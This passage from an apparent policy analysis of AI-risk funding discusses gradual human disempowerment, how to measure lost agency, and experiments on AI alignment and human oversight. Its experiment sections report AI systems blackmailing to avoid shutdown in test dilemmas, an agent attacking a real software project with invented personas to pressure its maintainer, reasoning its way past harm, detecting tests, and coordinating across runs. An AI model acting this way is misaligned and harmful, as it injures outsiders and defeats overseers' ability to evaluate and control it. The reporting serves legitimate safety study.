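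The most disputed item is AI that complements people instead of replacing them. Douglas wants to extend the period in which a person with AI outperforms AI alone, because people can still do a great deal during that time. Greenblatt replies in the comments that full automation would follow soon anyway, and that better tools for people tend to speed up general AI as well. Another commenter argues that most of the commercial value comes from removing the person altogether. The more important point for a funder is probably one from Greenblatt's own post, that companies already have huge incentives to build tools that make workers more productive.

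Developing indicators of disempowerment is a better candidate for outside funding. Douglas said it was the project he most wished he could do but was not working on.

### Counting who can still decide

Since then, Moon and Boudreaux (2026), of the US policy research organisation RAND, have proposed a way to measure the loss. Their paper, *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. In that theory, a coalition is decisive over a choice if its members get their way whenever they all agree. It is minimal if removing any one member would end that power. Moon and Boudreaux would track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and whether their members are people or AI systems.

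Suppose a committee of five managers at the pump maker approves suppliers by majority vote. Any three of them can settle a decision, and there are ten possible groups of three.

| Committee | Minimal decisive coalitions | Members in each | All human | All AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five managers | 10 | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Three managers | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Three managers, two AI agents | 10 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
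| Two managers, three AI agents | 10 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

If two of the five managers retire and nobody replaces them, fewer people decide. Moon and Boudreaux call this route human disenfranchisement. If AI agents take the empty seats, the route is AI enfranchisement. If an agent then replaces one more manager, the agents can approve anything without the managers, who now need an agent's support to approve anything.

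The remaining route, agenda control, is harder to see. All five managers keep their votes, but an AI agent chooses which three of forty suppliers they hear about. Counting votes would not reveal this change. An auditor would have to ask which choices the managers can settle, and would find that they have no say over the other 37 suppliers. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the subtlest of the three routes, because people wouldn't know that the missing options existed.

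The model has an end state in which a single minimal coalition decides everything. That coalition need not include any AI. For example, three generals who run a country by unanimous agreement would qualify. The measure could therefore detect power concentration as well as gradual disempowerment, but telling them apart would require checking who belongs to the coalition.

Most real institutions don't have voting rules this tidy, and Boudreaux also suggests simpler indicators: how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision an AI system handles. But overrides may become rarer either because reviewers have stopped paying attention or because the AI has stopped making mistakes, and researchers need experiments on human oversight to tell which. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* raises a similar problem with measures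 of AI adoption. A programmer who has AI write all their code may have gained power rather than lost it, so the post suggests supplementing these measures with interviews and other social research.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tried to measure disempowerment more directly. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the AI might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgements for them or take over decisions that depended on their values. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Among conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the people who leave ratings may have changed. Users also rated these conversations higher than average, which is a reason to doubt that customer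 satisfaction will reveal a loss of influence. However, the study covers individuals, not institutions, and it measures the potential for harm more than harm itself.

Moon and Boudreaux recommend testing how AI systems affect human decision-making, alongside existing tests of the systems' capabilities. They also want policymakers to consider minimum levels of human participation in fields such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. Like the signature law, a minimum could fail if the required person approves everything. Their advice to check whether an organisation could return decisions to people is more robust, because a drill can test it. The pump maker could keep a few buyers who negotiate some contracts without AI, and switch off its agents for one week a year.

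Boudreaux gives three reasons why a loss might become permanent. AI systems in charge would have to agree to hand power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from thousands of procedures would be expensive. Annual drills would help with the last two. Skills could also disappear abruptly. In a model from MIT, very accurate AI discourages people from learning for themselves, and the shared knowledge that their learning maintains can decline to a tipping point. If that is right, a firm or ministry has to protect its expertise before a shortage is visible.

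### If people fight back

All of this assumes that people will let their influence go. Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity* that they probably won't, at least not quietly. Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios, including the one in Kulveit and colleagues' paper, contain only feedback that makes matters worse, and largely leave out how a society notices a change and resists it.

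Jedlička thinks several mechanisms are missing. People act on what they expect, as depositors do when a rumour causes a bank run, so fear of advanced AI could change politics before the AI exists. People also organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12, and Hollywood's writers drew attention to their demands about AI by striking in 2023. Countries also differ, and the European Union's labour protections and social insurance may help it absorb job losses. Early choices can become locked in, as when Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks. Finally, individuals may become attached to AI companions or rebel against systems that seem to limit their freedom. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which such reactions become strong enough to redirect AI development.

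This is a good argument against a smooth and uniform decline, but a weaker argument against the risk itself. The machine-breakers lost, and Jedlička accepts that a government that suppresses a revolt can emerge stronger. The paper gives no probabilities and doesn't rule out disempowerment. Duvenaud even expects resistance to be part of the process. He thinks that if a third of the population had no job and plenty of time to protest, governments would feel compelled to restrict people's freedoms.

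People also need a visible grievance before they resist. Mass layoffs provide one, but raising a purchasing threshold from $10,000 to $1 million does not, and Boudreaux thinks the loss of control might feel like a relief. Society's natural defences are therefore likely to be strongest against job losses and weakest against quiet delegation and agenda control.

The criticism gives a funder reason to expect a smaller danger. In the earlier invented example, halving the probability of institutional catastrophe would halve the good done by the next $10 million spent on institutional work, but that money would still do more than three times as much good as the same sum spent on agentic work. The benefit would shrink further if unions and voters were going to do the same work without outside money, as they might on layoffs.

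Measurement remains the strongest proposal, because people can't resist a loss they haven't noticed. Democratic procedures and the freedom to organise become more important, since they give conflict a peaceful outlet. Redistribution and protected jobs gain a second purpose, which is to prevent the hostile political blocs that Jedlička expects unaddressed job losses to produce. Plans for a uniform global limit on AI look less promising if countries adopt AI at different speeds and under different institutions. Local rules are easier to pass, but they leave firms exposed to foreign competitors.

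Preserving people's ability to take decisions back from AI is valuable whether resistance comes early, late or not at all. It matters even to those who would rather wait, such as Tom Davidson, who suggests in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that society can tackle gradual problems as they emerge, with AI's help. If a ministry decides in ten years to take back decisions it has handed to AI, it will need officials who still know how to make them.

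## Whether institutional work can wait for aligned AI

Davidson would leave gradual disempowerment for later partly because he doubts that it is a separate danger. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes he wrote after spending a couple of days on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, he argues that the convincing versions either rely on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding most of the power. Other researchers already work on both problems. He guesses that the remaining version, in which every human loses power even though researchers have solved alignment, is ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

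He reaches this conclusion by asking who would lose power. People may stop earning wages, but some will still own the machines. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners. If they earn wages, the number of systems can grow as fast as people can make chips, so competition may push wages down to the cost of running the systems and leave them nothing to save. A government could also tax AI wages at more than 50%. People with money would then still decide which films, news and ideas found a market.

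As for the state, Davidson can't see how the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies would lose power. There are only a few dozen of them, and if alignment worked, each could ask a truthful AI where events were heading. He expects they would see the danger and agree to stop.

Davidson accepts that none of this protects the majority. He thinks most people could lose their influence without anybody plotting to take it, because owners and officials let markets run. Precautions against an AI-enabled coup would not prevent that, but wider ownership and votes that still count might. Calling the outcome power concentration therefore reclassifies much of the institutional work without making it unnecessary.

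The tenfold guess does not by itself show that institutional work can wait. One of the paper's co-authors replied under the post that a danger need only be likely enough to deserve some attention, not as likely as the others. In the invented example used earlier, if the institutional danger were lowered to 2%, a tenth of the agentic one, the next $10 million would still reduce risk by 0.04 percentage points if spent on institutional work, compared with 0.028 points if spent on agentic work.

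### Whom the aligned AI would answer to

Kulveit replied under the post that the danger depends on what "aligned" means. If it means that AI carries out what humanity would want after careful reflection, he agrees with Davidson that little danger remains. But people usually mean only that a system does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. Kulveit thinks people could still lose power to AI of that kind. Davidson answered that if AI met even this weaker standard, he would be much less worried about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI.

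Suppose a finance ministry runs on AI that is aligned in the modest sense. If the AI serves the ministry as an institution, Kulveit expects officials to end up approving whatever it produces, with no human holding real power. If it serves the president personally, the republic becomes a dictatorship, and he expects citizens and the rest of the state to fight that. Davidson asks why the officials in the first case wouldn't notice and change the AI's goals, and why an AI that serves the state would neglect the state's formal duty to protect its people.

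Kulveit answers that leaders of large organisations often serve the organisation more than they direct it. He points to Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which descends from customs collectors of about the 13th century. The king once had real influence over the duties and could spend the proceeds. He no longer has either power, though officials still collect the money in his name.

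A commenter objected that English kings did notice they were losing power. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, James II lost his throne, and later monarchs gave up their remaining power after seeing what happened to those who resisted. This is a good objection. The history suggests that rulers notice when they are losing power, as Davidson expects, though it also shows that their formal titles didn't protect them.

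Ordinary savers are in a weaker position than kings or presidents. Davidson expects AI to invest people's money for them, much as venture capitalists do for their clients today. Another commenter pointed out that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their advice. Anthropic has since gone public (Mills 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*), but people who had to wait until then missed the earlier growth. Davidson replied that such rules favour the humans with access over everyone else, including AI systems, which again means power concentration. The commenter also noted that people who lose their savings can go back to work as long as work pays, but without wages, a single theft or bad law could leave them with nothing.

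### When everyone can see the problem and nobody stops

Davidson's few dozen leaders might understand the danger and carry on anyway. The co-author who questioned his tenfold comparison imagines a leader who accepts a century of wealth and power in return for letting an AI take over afterwards. Each leader who takes that deal puts pressure on the rest, since those who refuse may lose power before their patience benefits them. The leaders would also have to agree how to divide the gains from cooperating, and no division is obviously right. *Human empowerment in an AI society* likewise argues that every party can lose influence at once, and compares this to countries in an arms race that none of them wanted.

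This still sounds like misalignment to Davidson, because a leader with an aligned AI could hand over to a system that represented the leader's interests. The co-author thinks the safe system may perform so much worse that competition stops people from using it, even though it exists.

Whether institutional work can wait depends largely on whether safety slows a firm once or every year. Take two equal firms whose businesses grow by 20% a year. If one loses a full year to making its AI safe and then keeps pace, its share of their combined business settles at about 45%, which it can survive. If safety instead lowers its growth to 15% every year, its share falls to 30% after 20 years and keeps shrinking toward zero unless a rule binds its rival too. In that case, institutional design would matter even after a technical solution arrived.

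Davidson also made the strongest opposing case he could, and found it more convincing than he had expected. In it, AI systems don't seek power, but they aren't fully honest or loyal either. Customers prefer assistants that flatter them, so companies stop offering ones that are truthful about awkward subjects. People keep deploying these assistants to stay competitive, until more than 99% of what the systems produce serves no human purpose. Warnings sound like attacks from the other side, and most people ignore them.

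His main doubt about this story is that a half-aligned state may not last. Millions of AI researchers, thinking more than 100 times as fast as people, could spend those years improving alignment. But somebody would have to want the results, and a company that profits from flattery has little reason to pay for an assistant that tells its customers or managers what they don't want to hear.

### The arithmetic of waiting

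Davidson thinks most of the work on institutional risk should come later, even if the risk is real. AI takeovers and coups may become visible only when it is too late to respond, and whoever is behind them will resist, so people have to prepare in advance. Gradual disempowerment happens in the open, over years. People will understand it better once it has started, and they will have powerful AI to help.

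A simple inequality shows what this argument needs. Let a unit of institutional effort today do one unit of good. Suppose that the same effort later is *k* times as effective, but that the chance to act closes before then with probability *q*. The expected value of waiting is *k* multiplied by the probability that the chance is still open, so waiting wins when

*k* × (1 − *q*) > 1.

If later effort is three times as effective (*k* = 3) and the opportunity closes with a probability (*q*) of 50%, waiting is worth 1.5 units, compared with 1 unit for acting now. If *q* is 70%, waiting is worth only 0.9 units. The break-even point for *k* = 3 is about 67%. Even if later effort were ten times as effective, acting now would be better once *q* passed 90%.

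Davidson's reasons mostly concern *k*, while the replies to him mostly concern *q*, though some also cast doubt on *k*. One co-author asked why political leaders so regularly choose bad advisers today. If they choose AI advisers just as badly, the availability of better advice will change little.

The chance to act could close if automated states no longer depend on their people's labour and taxes. Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, shares this worry with Kulveit and colleagues in *These Parchment Barriers*. In ten years, citizens may see exactly what is wrong but have no way to make anyone listen. Expertise can also disappear, as it did among the pump maker's buyers.

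The two quantities also tend to rise together, because AI that is capable enough to help reform institutions is capable enough to replace the people in them. Worse, replacement may come first, because an agent can take over approving invoices without knowing how to redesign a tax system. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to the company's stock market filing. Writing code differs greatly from governing a country, but the figure shows how much important work a firm will delegate before anyone has AI that can be trusted with constitutional reform.

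With invented numbers, a funder's choice might look like this:

| Years of waiting | *k* | *q* | Value of a unit of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 6 | 5 | 70% | 1.5 |
| 9 | 10 | 95% | 0.5 |

Here a funder gains by waiting three years and still does well by waiting six, but one that waits nine would have done better to spend everything at the start. Nobody knows which row applies to them, and it is easier to see how effective AI advisers are than to see that a political opportunity is closing.

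Some early work also lowers *q*. In the earlier case, where *k* is 3 and *q* is 70%, suppose that spending a tenth of the budget now on measuring the loss of influence and preserving human expertise cuts *q* to 50%. The other nine tenths are then worth 0.9 × 3 × 0.5 = 1.35 units later, which is more than either spending everything now on direct solutions (1.0) or waiting with all of it (0.9). The split beats both alternatives as long as the early work brings *q* below about 63%.

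This seems to be the best answer to Davidson. His argument is fairly strong against designing the institutions of 2040 today, since people with better tools may do that better, but it is weak against efforts to preserve the ability to act, which nobody can make once that ability is gone. The share of the budget these efforts deserve depends on *q*, and informed people disagree widely about its value. Davidson expects at least the people at the top to keep enough control to respond, while *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* treats disempowerment as the default outcome even if AI is aligned with its user and its developer.

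### Whether handing over decisions is bad at all

The inequality assumes that people should want to keep their influence, but Davidson isn't sure they should. He writes that humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that refusing to hand decisions to an aligned AI that does better on every count "could be a grave mistake". He compares human decision-makers in such a world to a ten-year-old with large responsibilities. If he is right, a law that reserves decisions for people could do harm by preventing better decisions.

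Much of the disagreement is about whether people could take back decisions they had handed to AI. A patient who lets a surgeon operate gives up control for an afternoon and can choose another surgeon next time. A society that can't reverse its choice depends on the AI being correctly aligned at the start and staying that way. Davidson wants strong evidence of deep alignment before any handover, and he told one of the co-authors that people should plausibly hold AI that governs to a higher standard than not seeking power.

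Company leaders took the argument public in November 2026. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that if curing cancer meant losing "all agency and control", that was "a terrible sales pitch". On 22 November, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* reports that Wang found it hard to imagine people keeping control over AI 1,000 times as capable as they were in every field.

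Three days later, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that a consensus had formed among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills attributed this to people familiar with internal discussions. He also cited Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, who said in February that people would want AI to take over where lives or safety were at stake. Supporters of this view argue, for example, that people should drive much less once self-driving cars are demonstrably safer. Mills also reported Amodei as saying that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they decide worse. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei has often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

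Amodei rejected the article the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that AI should answer to legitimate democratic processes. In his statement, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *Being Against Handoverism*, Amodei argued that the case against autocracy applies equally to government by AI, even if autocrats or machines decided faster or better. He also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Axios stood by its article, which its spokesperson said had covered Anthropic's response at length.

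The denial and the report contradict each other less than the tone suggests. Amodei described his own position, whereas the report's central claim was about some of his employees. His February remark also fits his denial if he was talking about tasks such as driving, though The Straits Times notes that his response did not address his earlier remarks. Mowshowitz found the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements.

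Amodei's distinction between governing a society and completing a task matters more for the institutional model. He opposes AI government but has a mixed view of AI that drives cars, designs drugs or writes software from start to finish, and he would consider slowing some uses to protect jobs or to keep people supervising AI development. The pump maker's agents only completed tasks. Nobody gave them authority over the firm, but its managers still lost control of purchasing. A ban on AI government might not prevent the same process in a ministry, where officials delegate the research, then the drafting, then the choice of options.

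Ball describes how competition can produce this result in OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that gives his own views. He argues that managers who only slow their company down have a powerful reason to take their "hands off the wheel". The title refers to his view that many people in technology expect human primacy to end but seldom say so. He doesn't assume that they welcome the prospect.

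OpenAI's later statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, goes further than Amodei's distinction by warning that people may be unable to control even perfectly aligned AI if it is vastly beyond their understanding. It proposes limits on how far AI may exceed people, which would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. OpenAI would base these limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and would make the first threshold depend on whether people can still monitor the system.

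Mowshowitz doubts that any company has a workable alternative to handing over, short of not building superintelligence. The alternatives he has seen look either worse or too unstable to last. A limit on capability would require every leading developer to keep to it. Davidson expects a few dozen well-advised leaders to solve this same coordination problem. If the limit held, people would stay useful for longer and *q* would fall, but the AI advisers that Davidson wants to wait for would also be less capable, so *k* would fall too.

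## Experiments on AI systems

AI advisers, delegates and purchasing agents all have to behave well in situations their developers did not foresee. Two sets of experiments from 2026 provide evidence on whether training can achieve that. In the first, researchers at Anthropic trained misbehaviour out of older versions of Claude. In the second, testers for the British government saw a newer version attack a stranger's software project.

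### Teaching reasons as well as answers

In 2025 Anthropic put AI systems from several developers into fictional dilemmas. In the best-known one, a system could avoid shutdown by blackmailing an engineer. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail up to 96% of the time, as quoted in skybrian-links' *Teaching Claude why*.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but concluded that the main problem was a lack of safety training for situations like the dilemmas, in which Claude acted alone and used software tools. Nearly all of its safety training had consisted of conversations. They think Claude relied on what it had learned from human writing, including science fiction about hostile machines. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had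 a name other than Claude.

To compare remedies, researchers used three dilemmas that gave Sonnet 4 a reason to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It did so 22% of the time on average. The researchers then trained copies of the model on different material and repeated the test. The table gives the amount of training material in tokens (words or parts of words).

| Training material | Tokens | Misbehaviour afterwards |
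|---|---|---|
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of those examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The examples in the first row all showed the right action, but they barely helped until they included good reasons for it. The advice was even more efficient, although the AI in those conversations faced no temptation and took no action. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

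Kutasov and colleagues also trained systems on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. In the best case, this training cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards.

The kinds of training differed most in how far their effects spread beyond the test. Training directly on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received such training, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. The copy of Sonnet 4 trained on the advice did best on the audit's overall measure of misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues consider training on the test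 risky because it hides misalignment without removing much of it.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside AI systems, is less encouraging. It says that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both accounts can be true, because Lindsey describes what often happens, while Kutasov and colleagues found that some methods carried over to particular tests, mostly on small and medium-sized versions of Claude. Kutasov and colleagues also say that their methods would not stop a system from learning to cheat if its other training rewarded cheating. This limitation could be large, because developers increasingly train agents by rewarding them for finishing hard tasks.

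### The July test

Anthropic says it has used the new methods on every production version of Claude since Opus 4.5, so it presumably used them on Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026. In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was measuring how well seven AI systems could break into simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which the systems had access to the real internet and the developers' cybersecurity safeguards were switched off. AISI used these settings to see the most that the systems could do.

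In ten of the runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

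The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But Mythos 5 also went out of bounds in runs where it had what it needed. AISI had not told it to leave outsiders alone, because such an instruction had not seemed necessary before.

Cases this serious appear to be rare. For *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its own tests and training runs and found four incidents in which Claude had broken into outside systems. All four happened in cybersecurity tests that one partner had built and that had internet access by mistake. A purchasing agent would seldom face such a task, though it might well face a sales target it could not meet honestly.

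The July test supports the agentic model's claim about instrumental convergence, since Mythos 5 sought access that nobody had given it and deceived people who stood in its way. But AISI had supplied the goal, and the fictional dilemmas have the same limitation because they gave each system a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. Neither experiment shows a system that keeps a goal of its own over months and conceals it, which was the part of the argument that Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind were least sure about.

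### What changed the behaviour

Mythos 5 had described its targets as "personas", so it might have mistaken them for part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They added up to 16 statements to the summary of earlier work that the agent relied on just before it submitted the code. The statements indicated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the agent continue in a simulation with no internet access, 25 times for each number of statements they tried.

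Once about four statements had been added, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack was out of bounds and would harm someone. But it attacked in every run, even with all 16 statements. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

That last result is alarming, but it also shows that a plain prohibition worked far better than any information about the victim. This lesson is useful and easy to apply for a firm that uses agents, but it is incomplete because the firm can only prohibit actions it has thought of.

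Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that the AI systems engaged in "motivated reasoning". They listed 15 bad arguments that the systems gave about the maintainer, such as inferring from a file written for an AI coding assistant that the maintainer must be an AI too. All 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made it acceptable to continue, and Mythos 5 used more of them than any other system. The researchers suggest that training may have favoured whatever reasoning lets a system finish its task, but this remains a hypothesis because they had no access to details of the training.

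Other systems had the same problem to a lesser degree. In replays of the incident, six of the seven systems in the main comparison often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. Anthropic's own replays show a wider gap between systems. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0–13% for three other systems.

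AISI also built 100 new simulated scenarios to find out whether the incident was a fluke. The table shows how often each system tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Developer | System | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
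| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

Anthropic's systems improved after Mythos 5, while OpenAI's got worse with each release. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but they gave different reasons for holding back. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so a more capable system with the same inclinations might have attacked. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of bounds, which is more reassuring if it would reason the same way outside a test.

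### Systems that notice the test

The newer versions of Claude that behaved well raised the possibility that their alignment was being tested much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. AISI therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from better detection of tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explains it.

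If something never happens in *n* independent trials, its true rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Opus 5.5 attempted no delivery in 300 runs, which suggests a rate below 1%. If, for illustration, it recognised the test in 90% of those runs and would have behaved well in them however it behaves when it suspects nothing, only the other 30 runs would be informative about situations in which it suspects nothing. The upper limit for those situations would be 10%. Even that is slightly too low, because AISI ran each scenario three times and repeated runs are not fully independent.

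Awareness of being tested can also make a system look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. It may have attacked because it thought nobody could get hurt, although the attacks went beyond its instructions. AISI advises evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when a system says it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 said in July that it was in a simulation and was wrong, and OpenAI has found similar statements in 0.76% of its internal traffic from real use.

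The setting also matters. The earlier *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, found no confirmed case of sabotage when four AI systems worked as coding assistants inside an AI laboratory. Someone who read only that study would worry too little, but reading only about the July test would probably lead them to expect too much trouble from an agent that pays invoices.

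In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) thought most systems of the time were "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about later, stronger ones. Part of the difficulty is that written reasoning is becoming less valuable, as Pachocki reported at OpenAI. Lindsey sees the same trend at Anthropic, where Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier versions at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Written reasoning can also mislead. In a separate incident, Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably have missed what Mythos 5 was doing, because the system's bad arguments made its actions look legitimate.

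### Several agents at once

The July test also showed, by accident, how agents in separate runs can cooperate. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse the accounts and material it had left behind. Later agents found and used these. This is a problem for control because a developer who restricts each agent separately may underestimate what they can do together. One agent's misbehaviour can also make the next agent's easier, so failures may not be independent.

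The episode is less informative about the institutional model, because these agents exceeded their instructions, whereas every agent in the pump maker's institutional story obeys. To test that story, an experimenter could set up a market of obedient agents, vary how strongly their firms compete, and count the decisions the owners still make. Simulations with hundreds of agents, of the kind Douglas proposes, could provide part of this test. But the owners would have to be real people, because a simulated manager who stops approving orders reflects only the assumptions built into the program or into the AI playing the part.

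### The value of more alignment work and more tests

Kutasov and colleagues' results suggest that alignment is more tractable than a pessimist would expect, at least for failures that developers have already found. In the earlier invented budget example, each doubling of spending on agentic risk removed 2% of the danger. These experiments could justify a higher figure, but it would have to reach about 14% for the next $10 million to do as much good on agentic risk as in the much smaller institutional field.

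Outside funding also adds least when it goes to known failures, because companies want to fix them and the work is getting cheaper. Digital Magazin's *Alignment sofort automatisiert* reports that an Anthropic system searched the research literature, proposed training methods, tested them and kept those that worked. It improved scores on all ten kinds of misbehaviour it targeted, with no loss of general ability. It is unclear whether the improvements extend beyond those ten benchmarks.

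An outside funder would therefore do better to pay for research on why only some training carries over, and on whether rewards for finishing tasks teach systems to reason badly. Both questions remain open, and the answers would apply to failures that nobody has seen yet. But much of this research needs access to training data and methods that companies keep private. Funders can't buy that access with a grant, though a government might be able to negotiate for it or require it.

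The case for spending more on evaluations is stronger if the money goes to better tests and not just to more of them. In the illustration above, if realistic scenarios raised the share of informative runs from 10% to 50%, the limit on Opus 5.5's rate would fall from 10% to 2%. Running the old scenarios five times as often would lower the limit by the same amount, but only if the system noticed the test in the same share of runs, and newer systems have tended to notice more often.

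Outside testers are worth funding even when a developer tests thoroughly, because the developer has an interest in attributing a better score to better training. These testers will have to spend part of their budget on containment. AISI's test put real people at risk, and AISI is now adding tighter controls on internet access and monitoring that can block an agent during a run. Those controls make an evaluation safer, but if agents can easily notice them, they also give the agent another clue that it is being tested.

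## Experiments on human oversight, cash support and group decisions

A law requiring a person to sign every large pump contract protects the firm only if that person would notice a bad one. Most of the experimental evidence on the institutional model's remedies concerns human oversight of this kind. Researchers have also tested cash support and the use of AI to help groups reach decisions.

An AI system has a human in the loop when a person must review or approve its decisions. The best-known threat to this arrangement is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort, or when they already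 had a favourable view of AI.

### Whether a person improves the decision

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving input from the AI.

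To compare such different tasks, they used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by how widely individual scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. On average, people with AI did better than people without it (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

The result depended heavily on who was stronger. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person produced worse results than leaving the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One of the studies used the same set-up for several tasks, with AI that was right 73% of the time:

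| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also bad at judging when to overrule it.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the meta-analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers and extract the numbers. By 26 October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is less certain, because only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. People and AI together did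 better when they handled different parts of the task, though other features of those experiments might explain that.

For a firm, the problem gets worse as AI improves. Review by the pump maker's buyers raises the quality of decisions as long as the buyers judge contracts better than its AI agents do. Once the agents judge contracts better, the review probably lowers quality, and a rival that drops human review gets faster and better decisions.

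But accuracy is only part of the reason to keep people in the loop. Under the institutional model, they should also be there so that somebody can refuse and somebody still knows how to do the work. A reviewer who slightly lowers the average score could be worth having for either reason, but these experiments didn't measure whether people could refuse or whether they kept their skills.

### Reviewers and planted errors

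Average scores can also hide the rare, serious mistakes that a reviewer most needs to catch, so several researchers have planted errors in the AI's work.

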